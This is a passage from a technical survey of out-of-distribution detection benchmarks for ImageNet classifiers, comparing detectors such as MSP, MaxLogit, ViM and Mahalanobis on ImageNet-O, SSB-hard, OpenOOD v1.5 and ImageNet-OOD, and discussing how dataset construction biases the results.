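The table gives the values for two correlations. AUPR assumes the proportions of ImageNet-O, with 2,000 OOD and 10,000 ID images.

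| Model | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the models, before filtering | 92% | 36% | 76% |
| Filtering model | 21.5% | 100% | 11% |
| Second model, correlation 0.9 | 32% | 100% | 11% |
| Second model, correlation 0.6 | 59% | 95% | 20% |

The second model also inverts the ranking if its average score on the kept images exceeds 2, which happens at correlations above about 0.71. At lower correlations, its AUROC is better than chance but still far below the original 92%. The second model gives these images lower scores than the first did because part of what made them score high was specific to the first model.

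The cut-off matters as much as the correlation. With a cut-off of 1.5, which 69% of the ID images exceed, the filtering model would have an AUROC of 53%. Filtering always makes the test harder for the filtering model, but its AUROC falls below 50% only if the cut-off is strict enough.

The example also explains why MaxLogit fails. MaxLogit and MSP use the same logits on a given network, so their scores for OOD images should be strongly correlated. Replacing one with the other is therefore like moving to the row with a correlation of 0.9, where AUPR barely changes.

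### AUROC and FPR95

Later papers report AUROC and FPR95, which are easier to compare with results on other test sets. Wang and colleagues tested nine detectors with ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50, using the ImageNet-1K validation set as the ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors with the plain ResNet-50 and reported the best result for each metric.

| Backbone and detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
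|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d, MSP | 56.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50d, MaxLogit | 54.4% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50d, Energy | 54.0% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50d, ReAct | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50d, Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50d, ViM | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, best of 21 | 79.5% | 69.2% |

These figures seem to conflict with the AUPR results, because MSP scores worse than chance on ResNet-50 by AUPR but better than chance on ResNet-50d by AUROC. The choice of ID images is unlikely to explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used all 1,000 classes, which should make the test harder.

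The more likely reason is that the images were not chosen using ResNet-50d, which resembles the filtering network but has a different design and its own trained weights. Its results with MSP look like the illustration at a correlation of 0.6, where AUROC is somewhat above 50% and FPR95 is still about as bad as chance. The best result for the plain ResNet-50 doesn't conflict with a bad result for MSP either, because many of the other detectors use the features.

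AUPR also doesn't show how strongly a ranking is inverted, because a few easy images can raise it close to the chance level. In the illustration's filtering model, if one OOD image in 20 scores below every ID image and the others keep their distribution, AUPR rises from 11% to 15.6%, although AUROC is only 25%. ResNet-50's AUPR of 16.20%, just below the chance level of 16.67%, could therefore come from either a nearly random ranking or a strongly inverted one.

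Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, report results that are hard to reconcile with others. They tested ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image. Their best AUROC was 82.18%, with ResNet-152, and their best AUPR was 60.25%, with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. By comparison, Wang and colleagues measured AUROCs between 53% and 63% for ODIN on four backbones trained only on ImageNet-1K, and VGG-16 with MSP had an AUPR of 16.58% in the original results. Srivastava and colleagues used the OOD images to help choose ODIN's two settings and picked the best of many combinations, so their figures are too optimistic. They also do not state how many ID images they used, so the chance level of their AUPR is unknown. The results of Wang and colleagues are a better guide to how a detector performs without access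 to the test images.

### Which detectors the filter favours

On ResNet-50d, the Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 24 points of AUROC. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to information that the final layer discards and only feature-based detectors can use. But the filter removed every OOD image with a low MSP, regardless of its Mahalanobis distance, so such a gap would appear even if the two detectors were equally good on unfiltered images.

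OpenImage-O helps separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues built this set of 17,632 OOD photographs from a collection of Flickr images. People checked every image, without selecting images by classifier confidence. The table compares AUROC on ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O for the four backbones trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Backbone | MSP, OpenImage-O | MSP, ImageNet-O | Mahalanobis, OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis, ImageNet-O |
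|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 84.5% | 56.1% | 89.5% | 80.2% |
| BiT | 84.2% | 57.1% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| RepVGG | 85.1% | 61.7% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| DeiT-base | 84.0% | 63.7% | 89.0% | 76.0% |

BiT, a large ResNet variant, shows the difference best. On OpenImage-O, MSP and Mahalanobis are nearly equal, with MSP one point better, but on ImageNet-O MSP is 23 points worse. Someone who tested only on ImageNet-O would conclude that the features are far more informative than the softmax.

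The explanation of Wang and colleagues still has some support. Feature-based detectors also beat MSP by a wide margin on Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces that was not filtered against a classifier. On BiT, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 97.3% on Textures, compared with 79.8% for MSP. Features therefore carry additional information about some kinds of OOD image. However, the size of their advantage on ImageNet-O is a poor guide to how useful they would be elsewhere, because an unknown part of it comes from how the images were selected.

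Wang and colleagues also found that, with BiT, the best of their nine detectors scores 14.4 points of AUROC above the average on ImageNet-O, compared with 5.6 points on OpenImage-O. They take a large gap as a sign that a test set is easy to improve on, and attribute this to a narrow range of images. Another plausible cause is that ImageNet-O's images were selected against a single score.

### Whether the set is fair to different models

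The same problem arises when researchers use ImageNet-O to compare backbones. Its images were chosen because they fool ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 and similar models may rank below models that are no better overall.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the images also fool networks that weren't used to select them. They note that filtered language items, by contrast, often fail to transfer, even to weaker models. Their images transferred to every model they tested, including vision transformers, and they conclude from this that classifiers share weaknesses.

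The illustration supports this conclusion. A second model with independent errors would keep its AUROC of 92% on the filtered images, so a large drop means that the two models' errors are correlated. But the illustration also supports the objection, because its models are all equally good on unfiltered images yet score 21.5%, 32% and 59% on the filtered set. Transfer shows that the images are hard for other models too, but a fair comparison requires them to be equally hard for all the models.

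The AUPR results don't show which effect is larger. ResNet-50 is near the bottom of the list, which fits the objection, but weaker networks such as ResNet-18 are even lower. These weaker networks might do badly on any OOD images, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test the networks on an unfiltered sample of the same classes.

The comparison with OpenImage-O comes closer to such a test. The four backbones have similar classification accuracies, and with MSP they all score between 84.0% and 85.1% on OpenImage-O. Their scores are lower on ImageNet-O, and the sizes of the drops follow the order expected if the objection is right. ResNet-50d drops 28 points and BiT, another ResNet, drops 27. RepVGG, a convolutional network of a different design, drops 23, and DeiT-base, the transformer, drops 20.

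With only four backbones, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. The two sets also differ in their sources and subjects, so the filter may not have caused the whole drop. Some of the transfer must come from the photographs that do show an ID object, which any good classifier should recognise. With these reservations, the figures support both sides. The images are much harder than OpenImage-O for every backbone, as Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, and a lead of several points over a ResNet may be due to the filter.

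Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in a more systematic study of language tasks. Stronger filtering models produced test sets that were harder for nearly all models, but the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter did especially badly. Filtering also left a disproportionate number of items that human annotators disagreed about, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputed labels.

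Phang and colleagues offer a more benign explanation for part of the reshuffling. When all models score close to chance, a few items can change their order, whether or not the filter is biased. This also applies to the early results on ImageNet-O, where seven of the networks listed by Hendrycks and colleagues score between 16.0% and 17.2%. Differences of a few tenths of a point should not count as a ranking there. Phang and colleagues ask researchers to keep these effects in mind when they compare models, but do not advise against adversarial test sets altogether.

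### How far the difficulty has faded

By 2026, ImageNet-O was no longer especially hard for the best networks. Using EVA02-L with the Mahalanobis++ detector, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 18.0% and an AUROC of 95.8%. The best FPR95 for each of their six other modern backbones was between 22.7% and 38.4%, compared with 69.2% for ResNet-50. Several of these backbones, including EVA02-L, were trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the OOD images, so part of the improvement may come from earlier exposure to the OOD classes.

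ImageNet-O has also become easier relative to other test sets. Among the 14 earlier sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compare, it has the second-highest FPR95 for ResNet-50 but the eighth-highest for EVA02-L. IN1k-OOD is a useful comparison because its images also come from ImageNet-21K but were not filtered using ResNet-50.

| Best result of 21 detectors | ImageNet-O | IN1k-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FPR95 | 69.2% | 63.7% |
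| EVA02-L, FPR95 | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50, AUROC | 79.5% | 75.7% |
| EVA02-L, AUROC | 95.8% | 83.3% |

By FPR95, the filtered ImageNet-O is harder than the unfiltered IN1k-OOD for ResNet-50 but much easier for EVA02-L. By AUROC, ImageNet-O is easier for both networks, by 4 points for ResNet-50 and 12.5 points for EVA02-L. ID objects in the OOD images do not explain the difference for EVA02-L, because it remains on cleaned samples of the two sets, where the network's best FPR95 is 12.3% on ImageNet-O and 35.7% on IN1k-OOD. The students' preference for clear photographs may have made ImageNet-O easier for a network that does not share ResNet-50's errors.

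## SSB-hard: close classes and a thousand known ones

SSB-hard is a set of 49,000 photographs from 980 ImageNet-21K classes that lie close in meaning to the classes of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-O collects the errors of one network, whereas SSB-hard consists of whole classes, selected by their position in WordNet. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, introduced it as part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, or SSB. They wanted the unknown images to differ from the known ones in what they show, and as little as possible in how they look. Taking both from ImageNet serves that purpose. (Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field in which a system must reject unknown classes and also classify the known ones correctly.)

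### Distance in the WordNet tree

Vaze and colleagues start from ImageNet-21K-P, an edition of ImageNet-21K without its smallest classes. It has about 11,000 classes, so about 10,000 candidates remain once the ImageNet-1K classes are gone. For each candidate u, they count the steps d(u, k) through the WordNet tree to each ID class k, and add up all 1,000 results:

D(u) = Σₖ d(u, k)

They then sort the candidates by this total. One thousand classes with low totals form the hard half, SSB-hard, and one thousand with high totals form the easy half, SSB-easy. Each half originally had 50,000 images, 50 per class. The version of SSB-hard now in use has 980 classes, still with 50 images each.

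The doughnut, an OOD class, and the bagel, an ID class, illustrate the calculation. In WordNet, a bagel is a kind of bun, a bun is a kind of bread, and bread belongs to baked goods. A doughnut is a kind of friedcake, friedcake is a kind of cake, and cake also belongs to baked goods. The path between them goes up three steps and down three, so d(doughnut, bagel) = 6. Adding the doughnut's distances to the other 999 ID classes gives its total. Its rank by that total among the 10,000 candidates determines whether it enters the hard half, the easy half or neither.

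### Where tree distance and visual likeness part ways

The bagel contributes only 6 to a sum of 1,000 terms, most of them larger. If WordNet listed the doughnut as a kind of bun, its distance to the bagel would drop from 6 to 2, and its total would hardly change. But the doughnut is hard to detect because it resembles the bagel. A classifier can make a confident mistake when only one known class is similar, and the sum weights all classes equally.

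The level of detail in the tree matters far more. Suppose a search moves one step down the tree, from a class p to a narrower class u. The ID classes at or below u, n(u) in number, come one step closer, and all the others move one step further away. If WordNet were a strict tree, the totals would therefore obey

D(u) = D(p) + 1,000 − 2n(u)

No ID class lies below "friedcake" or "doughnut", so the doughnut's total is 1,000 higher than friedcake's and 2,000 higher than cake's. Those two levels add more than three hundred times as much to the total as the bagel does. A dog breed outside ImageNet-1K can also get a large total because it sits many levels down a finely divided branch, even though it resembles the hundred or so breeds in the dataset.

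Vaze and colleagues used a different rule for the smaller sets in their benchmark. Their bird images are labeled for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and they graded each unknown species by how closely it resembled the most similar known species. For cars, they built a rough hierarchy from the words in the class names, and they concede that it may not always match how similar the cars look.

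We can loosely compare the two rules by how far they separate easy classes from hard ones. The table gives the AUROC of MaxLogit with a ResNet-50.

| Known classes | Rule for difficulty | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | Most similar known species | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes | Sum over all known classes | 78.7% | 72.8% |

Splitting by attributes produces a gap of 9 points, and splitting by tree distance produces a gap of 6. The comparison favours the bird split, because Vaze and colleagues searched a million splits of the species for the one with the hardest unknown classes.

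Even so, tree distance predicts difficulty on average. When Vaze and colleagues drew ImageNet classes at random and increased the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points, a tenth of the difference between the easy and hard halves. They also judged that the hard classes looked far more like their ID counterparts than the easy classes did.

Images that contain ID objects make SSB-easy and SSB-hard look closer in difficulty than they are. With EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a best FPR95 of 30.0% on SSB-easy and 33.1% on SSB-hard. On small samples without ID objects (151 images from SSB-easy and 208 from SSB-hard), the rates were 7.3% and 24.0%. The standard errors are about 2 and 3 points, so sampling noise can't explain a gap this large.

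### OpenOOD v1.5: near and far

SSB-hard became a standard test through OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues paired it with NINCO as the near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same two sets for near-OOD in a benchmark of uncertainty methods.

The suite covers about 40 methods under one set of rules. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 of the ImageNet-1K validation images as the ID test set and keep the other 5,000 for tuning, together with 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. They tune each detector's adjustable settings for the best AUROC on these tuning images. Many earlier papers had tuned on the test images, which inflates results. Only far-OOD detection still gets an advantage from tuning, because one of its three test sets also comes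 from OpenImage-O.

Each group's result is an unweighted average over its test sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which has eight times as many images. The table lists ten detectors on a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 17.6 |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 16.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | 9.4 |
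| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 89.6% | 13.1 |
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 13.6 |
| DICE | 73.1% | 91.0% | 17.9 |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 20.6 |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% | 19.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% | 18.8 |

The best detector beats the MSP baseline by 10.5 points on the far sets but by only 2.2 points on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

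They also observe that near-OOD and far-OOD performance rise roughly together. This holds at the extremes, where ASH and ReAct lead both rankings and the same four detectors come last in both. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.42 over all 19 post-hoc detectors with results on ImageNet-1K, but about −0.8 for the 13 detectors between those extremes, so their order almost reverses. ViM drops from third in the far-OOD ranking to fourteenth in the near-OOD ranking, while MSP rises from fifteenth to seventh.

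One possible reason is that ViM and KNN give low scores to images with unusual features, which are common in close-ups of textured surfaces. A doughnut's features are ordinary for a network trained on thousands of bagel images, so these methods may not give it a low score. Relative Mahalanobis, which corrects for how unusual an image is overall, improves on the plain Mahalanobis distance by 22 points on near-OOD and 12 points on far-OOD, in line with its purpose.

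The near-OOD average also combines two quite different results. For relative Mahalanobis with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, *WeiPer* (2024) lists an AUROC of 72.9% on SSB-hard and 87.3% on NINCO. One likely cause is that NINCO's makers removed every image containing an ID object by hand, whereas they found ID objects in 41.6% of the clear cases they inspected in SSB-hard.

Images unrelated to the training classes can also be hard to detect. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used MaxLogit to detect unknown images. The AUROC was lower for random noise (73.5%) than for photographs from CIFAR-10 (77.7%), whose classes are similar to those in CIFAR-100.

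### FPR95 under OpenOOD's definition

Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positive class, so the suite's FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images.

*DiffAug* (2023) follows OpenOOD's near-OOD task and reports results for four detectors on SSB-hard with a ResNet-50. Their FPR95 ranges from 67.7% to 77.6% and their AUROC from 72.1% to 77.3%. A threshold strict enough to reject nearly all unknown images would also reject most known ones. The paper's method, also called DiffAug, trains the network on images that a diffusion model has blurred with noise and then restored. This lowers the detectors' average FPR95 from 73.4% to 70.3%.

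In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) report results for each test set in OpenOOD's smaller setting, ImageNet-200, which has only 200 ID classes. They call this ID set TinyImageNet, but their average baseline AUROCs exactly match those Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet-200. They describe FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so it is safest to compare these numbers only with each other.

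| Detector, 200 ID classes | FPR95, SSB-hard | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.0% | 43.7% | 35.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.9% | 42.1% | 32.5% |
| ViM | 71.3% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| ASH | 72.1% | 57.6% | 27.3% |
| KNN | 73.7% | 46.6% | 27.3% |

The detectors' ranking changes more clearly between far and near sets here than in the AUROC results. ASH, ViM and KNN all beat MSP by about 8 points on the far sets but do worse than MSP on both near sets. On NINCO, ASH is 14 points worse. Someone who chose a detector by its far-OOD results would have picked one of the weaker options for close classes.

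### From 200 known classes to 1,000

ImageNet-200 is meant to reduce the compute that experiments need. It uses the same OOD images as ImageNet-1K, so comparing the two also shows how detectors handle more ID classes. Moving from 200 to 1,000 ID classes lowers the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 83.3% to 76.0% and that of KNN from 81.6% to 71.1%. Of the 19 post-hoc detectors, only GradNorm, which uses gradients, does not get worse on near-OOD. Several detectors improve on far-OOD, including ASH, which rises from 93.9% to 95.7%.

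This comparison changes the network along with the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for 200 classes and the larger ResNet-50 for 1,000, and the larger network probably hides part of the drop in detection performance from adding classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) has MSP results for a ResNet-18 with all 1,000 classes, which allow a comparison with the architecture held fixed.

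| Test set | 200 ID classes | 1,000 ID classes | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 80.4% | 67.4% | 13.0 |
| NINCO | 86.3% | 77.5% | 8.8 |
| iNaturalist | 92.8% | 87.1% | 5.7 |
| Textures | 88.4% | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 89.2% | 81.5% | 7.8 |

With the same architecture, the average on the two near sets falls by 10.9 points, compared with 7.3 points for the larger network. The far-OOD average now falls too, by 7.8 points.

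Two separate effects can produce such a fall. The first concerns the unknown images. Every additional known class is another chance that something in the list resembles the unfamiliar object. Suppose, for illustration, that any given class has a probability of 0.1% of resembling it closely enough to cause a confident mistake. With K independent classes, the probability that at least one does so is

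1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴷ

This comes to 18% for 200 classes and 63% for 1,000. The actual growth should be slower because real classes are not independent. An object that resembles one breed of dog usually resembles several. Adding more *unknown* classes has no such effect, because each unknown image is still compared with the same known classes. This fits the small loss that Vaze and colleagues found with ten times as many unknown classes.

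A longer list of known classes also makes the classifier split its confidence between similar classes on more ID images, as with the dog photograph in the MaxLogit example. The scores of these images then fall towards those of the unknown ones.

OpenOOD's results fit Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for MaxLogit. With 200 classes, MaxLogit is 0.4 points worse than MSP on near-OOD and 1.0 point better on far-OOD. With 1,000 classes, it is 0.4 points better on near-OOD and 4.3 points better on far-OOD. Its advantage therefore grows with the number of classes but remains tiny on close classes. MaxLogit corrects the loss of confidence on known images, but it doesn't help when an unknown object resembles a known class.

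MOS, a training method by Huang and Li, addresses the same problem by sorting the classes into groups, so that similar classes are compared within a group. It is one of the few methods in OpenOOD that do better with 1,000 classes than with 200, and its near-OOD score rises from 69.8% to 72.9%. The network also changed from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, however, so the rise may have nothing to do with the grouping. MOS still scores below MSP in both settings.

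Other differences between the two settings make it hard to say how much of the fall is due to scale. The 200 classes come from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, so they are not a random fifth of ImageNet-1K. The 200-class classifier also learns from fewer images. The two ResNet-18 networks come from different papers, so their training may differ.

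Changes in what counts as OOD may matter most for SSB-hard. A photograph that shows one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is not a valid OOD image for the full classifier, but it is valid for the ImageNet-200 classifier if the object belongs to one of the 800 classes that ImageNet-200 leaves out.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If images with ID objects score like ordinary ID images, their AUROC is 50%. If they also make up 41.6% of the test set with 1,000 classes and a fifth of that share with 200, the AUROC on the remaining images would be about 80% with 1,000 classes and 83% with 200. The fall would then be about 3 points instead of 13. NINCO doesn't have this problem, so its fall of 8.8 points is better evidence that the number of known classes matters.

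### Classification accuracy and detection

Vaze and colleagues are best known for claiming that the more accurately a network classifies the known classes, the better it detects unknown ones. One might have expected the opposite, since a network that fits its own classes very closely could learn to assign every input to one of them.

Their first experiment used a small convolutional network on five standard datasets, with some classes held back as unknown. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 across MSP and two versions of ARPL, a more elaborate training method. They then tested several families of ImageNet classifiers. The correlation was 0.88 on SSB-hard and 0.63 on SSB-easy, and within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 on both. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included classes from both halves.

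They offer two explanations, one based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 70% of the cases in which its confidence is 70%. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of trouble. This argument is weak because calibration concerns only ID images. A network can be perfectly calibrated on them and still classify a doughnut as a bagel with full confidence.

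The other explanation rests on the observation that, during training on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known images grew much longer than those of unknown images. Longer features allow larger logits, which lower the training loss when the prediction is right. For difficult images, shorter features lower the loss. A stronger classifier should therefore widen the gap in feature length between familiar and doubtful images. MaxLogit preserves this gap, while the softmax largely removes it.

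A correlation between models could have some other cause, so changing the training of a single network is a stronger test. Vaze and colleagues did this on TinyImageNet, with 20 classes as known and 180 as unknown. They improved the training recipe step by step and used MaxLogit as the detector.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, gradual learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
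| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, with warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC both rise, but not in proportion. The second recipe gains 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC over the first. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less certain answers, gains only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC. Some of the improvement in detection must therefore come from the recipe itself rather than from better classification.

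The experiment also cast doubt on much of the reported progress. Published comparisons on this test had listed an AUROC of 57.7% for the MSP baseline, using networks trained for only 30 epochs. With the better training recipe and MaxLogit, the baseline averaged within 0.03 points of an ARPL variant with the same improvements. On SSB-hard, a version of ARPL scores 74.0% and MaxLogit 72.8%, although the ARPL classifier is slightly less accurate.

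Zhang and colleagues expected the link to carry over to transformers, but it did not. Their two vision transformers, trained on ImageNet-1K alone, reached accuracies of 81.1% and 81.6%, about 5 points above the ResNet-50, but had no clear advantage in detection. ASH and ReAct performed much worse on them than on the ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis performed better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers developed the detectors on those networks.

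The link between accuracy and OOD detection is stronger within one architecture. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 with six forms of data augmentation. Across these six networks and the standard one, the correlation between accuracy and the near-OOD AUROC of MSP is 0.87, very close to the value that Vaze and colleagues found for SSB-hard. For far-OOD it is only 0.33. This contrast between near and far is tentative, because it rests on seven networks and disappears with 200 ID classes, where both correlations are about 0.95. It is plausible, though, because telling a bagel from a doughnut takes the same kind of detailed knowledge as telling two known classes apart, while recognizing a close-up of gravel as OOD does not.

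Even then, a more accurate classifier may not improve detection with every detector. RegMixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, produced the most accurate of the seven ImageNet-200 classifiers. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. On the standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy is fixed at 76.2%, AUROC ranges from 49.7% to 78.2% depending on the detector.

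Detection can also improve while accuracy stays the same. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports AUROCs 1 to 2 points above the baseline of Vaze and colleagues on the benchmark's bird, car and aircraft sets, with no loss of accuracy. The method trains one network to imitate another on mixed images while discouraging features shared by many classes. This gain is small next to the 14 points that better training brought on TinyImageNet, so improving a poorly trained classifier is still the first thing to try when using MSP or MaxLogit.

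## ImageNet-OOD: new classes without a change of style

ImageNet-OOD is a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 ImageNet-21K classes. They show objects outside ImageNet-1K but otherwise look as much like ImageNet-1K photographs as possible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) built the set to test whether detectors respond to new classes or only to images that look different. Earlier results had left this open. Newer detectors beat MSP at recognising new classes, but several studies found that none of them beat MSP at detecting a classifier's mistakes.

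The older test sets could not settle the question. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, but many of its photographs show ID objects. The makers of NINCO and OpenImage-O checked their images by hand but departed from ImageNet's way of collecting them, so a detector might pick up a difference in style. (IN1k-OOD, despite its similar name, is a different set.)

### Construction

Yang and colleagues started from the same edition of ImageNet-21K as the makers of SSB-hard and narrowed it down in six steps.

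1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" went, for example, because ice cream is an ID class.
2. They removed the classes below "organism", where WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore" is neither above nor below "cattle" in the hierarchy, yet its photographs show cattle. This left 5,074 classes.
3. They kept only classes that share a direct parent with an ID class, as the food processor does with the microwave. This left 2,874.
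4. They looked at example images of each candidate beside its ID relatives, dropped the pairs that people cannot tell apart, and picked 1,000 classes. Viola and violin, for instance, differ mainly in size.
5. They removed classes that a classifier could treat as part of a broader known category.
6. They inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K photographs in a ResNet-50's features, and discarded confusing images and whole classes. "Aqualung" went because nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver, which is an ID class.

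A network trained only on dogs and vehicles can classify every image correctly by distinguishing animals from vehicles. A cat is then arguably an unusual-looking member of a known category. Yang and colleagues therefore broaden each ID class by moving it up the tree to one level below an ancestor it shares with another ID class, and drop the candidates that fall under the broadened class. The food processor remains a candidate because ImageNet-1K contains several kitchen appliances, so the network has to tell them apart.

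Comparing candidates only with sister classes made the manual work feasible. It reduced the number of comparisons from over five million (5,074 candidates against 1,000 ID classes) to 13,831. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took six.

The six-hour review allowed less than 0.7 seconds per image, so it can hardly have covered every background. For example, "volleyball net" is one of the 637 classes, and a photograph of a net may well include a volleyball, which is an ID object. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how many such images remain.

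### The missing animals

Removing organisms makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the nearest classes. About four in ten ImageNet-1K classes are animals, and the new classes closest to them are other breeds and species. NINCO includes classes like these, such as the cat-faced spider, which is very hard for detectors, while ImageNet-OOD has no animals. Dropping the viola also removes a near class, since a viola is a new class even if people mistake it for a violin.

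ImageNet-OOD's tool, appliance and food classes are close to ID classes by design. Each shares a direct parent with an ID class, so the two are only two steps apart in WordNet. SSB-hard uses the sum of distances to all 1,000 ID classes, which doesn't guarantee that any one of them is this close.

The removal of organisms was also incomplete. WordNet counts people and plants as organisms, but the published class list still contains more than 40 such classes, including nurse, referee, pumpkin and blueberry.

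### The gains on OpenImage-O disappear

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks from five families: ResNet, DenseNet, Wide ResNet, RegNet and ResNeXt. The table gives each detector's average AUROC against ImageNet-1K and its difference from MSP in points. Max-Cosine measures the angle between an image's features and each class's weights.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Difference from MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Difference from MSP |
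|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-B | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | +3.0 | 79.9% | +0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | +1.2 | 80.7% | +0.9 |
| MSP | 84.6% | – | 79.8% | – |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
| KNN | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, has the largest lead over MSP on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM also loses its lead there. Averaged over networks, no detector beats MSP by a full point on ImageNet-OOD, though ODIN beat it by 1.2 points in a separate test on one ResNet-50.

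The very low scores at the bottom of the table may partly reflect the detectors' settings. Yang and colleagues ran each detector on all 13 networks with its inventors' settings. ReAct's cap on the features may suit one network but remove too much in another. In OpenOOD v1.5, which tunes the settings for each network, ReAct was slightly better than MSP on near-OOD images.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to style. They looked at the images on which a detector and MSP disagreed most, and found that ViM gives low scores to pictures resembling textures and ASH-B to pictures containing text. The OpenImage-O examples looked less like ImageNet-1K photographs than the ImageNet-OOD examples did. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on a dozen images from each dataset.

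Classes closer to those in ImageNet-1K could also explain much of the loss. MSP scores 4.8 points lower on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. Other detectors' leads over MSP also shrank on the near-OOD images of OpenOOD v1.5, even though half of that average comes from NINCO, whose images may also differ from ImageNet-1K in style. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in both style and classes, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations. A better test keeps the classes fixed and changes the style.

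### Known objects in an unfamiliar style

Three existing datasets allow such a test. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet-1K photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. ImageNet-R has renditions of 200 classes, such as cartoons, toys and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes. All their images are ID because they show ImageNet-1K classes. Yang and colleagues used these sets in place of ordinary ID photographs and compared their scores with those of ImageNet-OOD.

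| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| ASH-B | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| MaxLogit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| KNN | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |

All nine detectors do worse than chance on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, tending to score unknown objects above known ones. With ViM, a random photograph of an unknown object scores higher than a random artistic image of a known one about 64% of the time. MSP is affected least and does only slightly worse than chance.

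A low score for a drawing might simply mean that the network failed to recognise the object. To check this, Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
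| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
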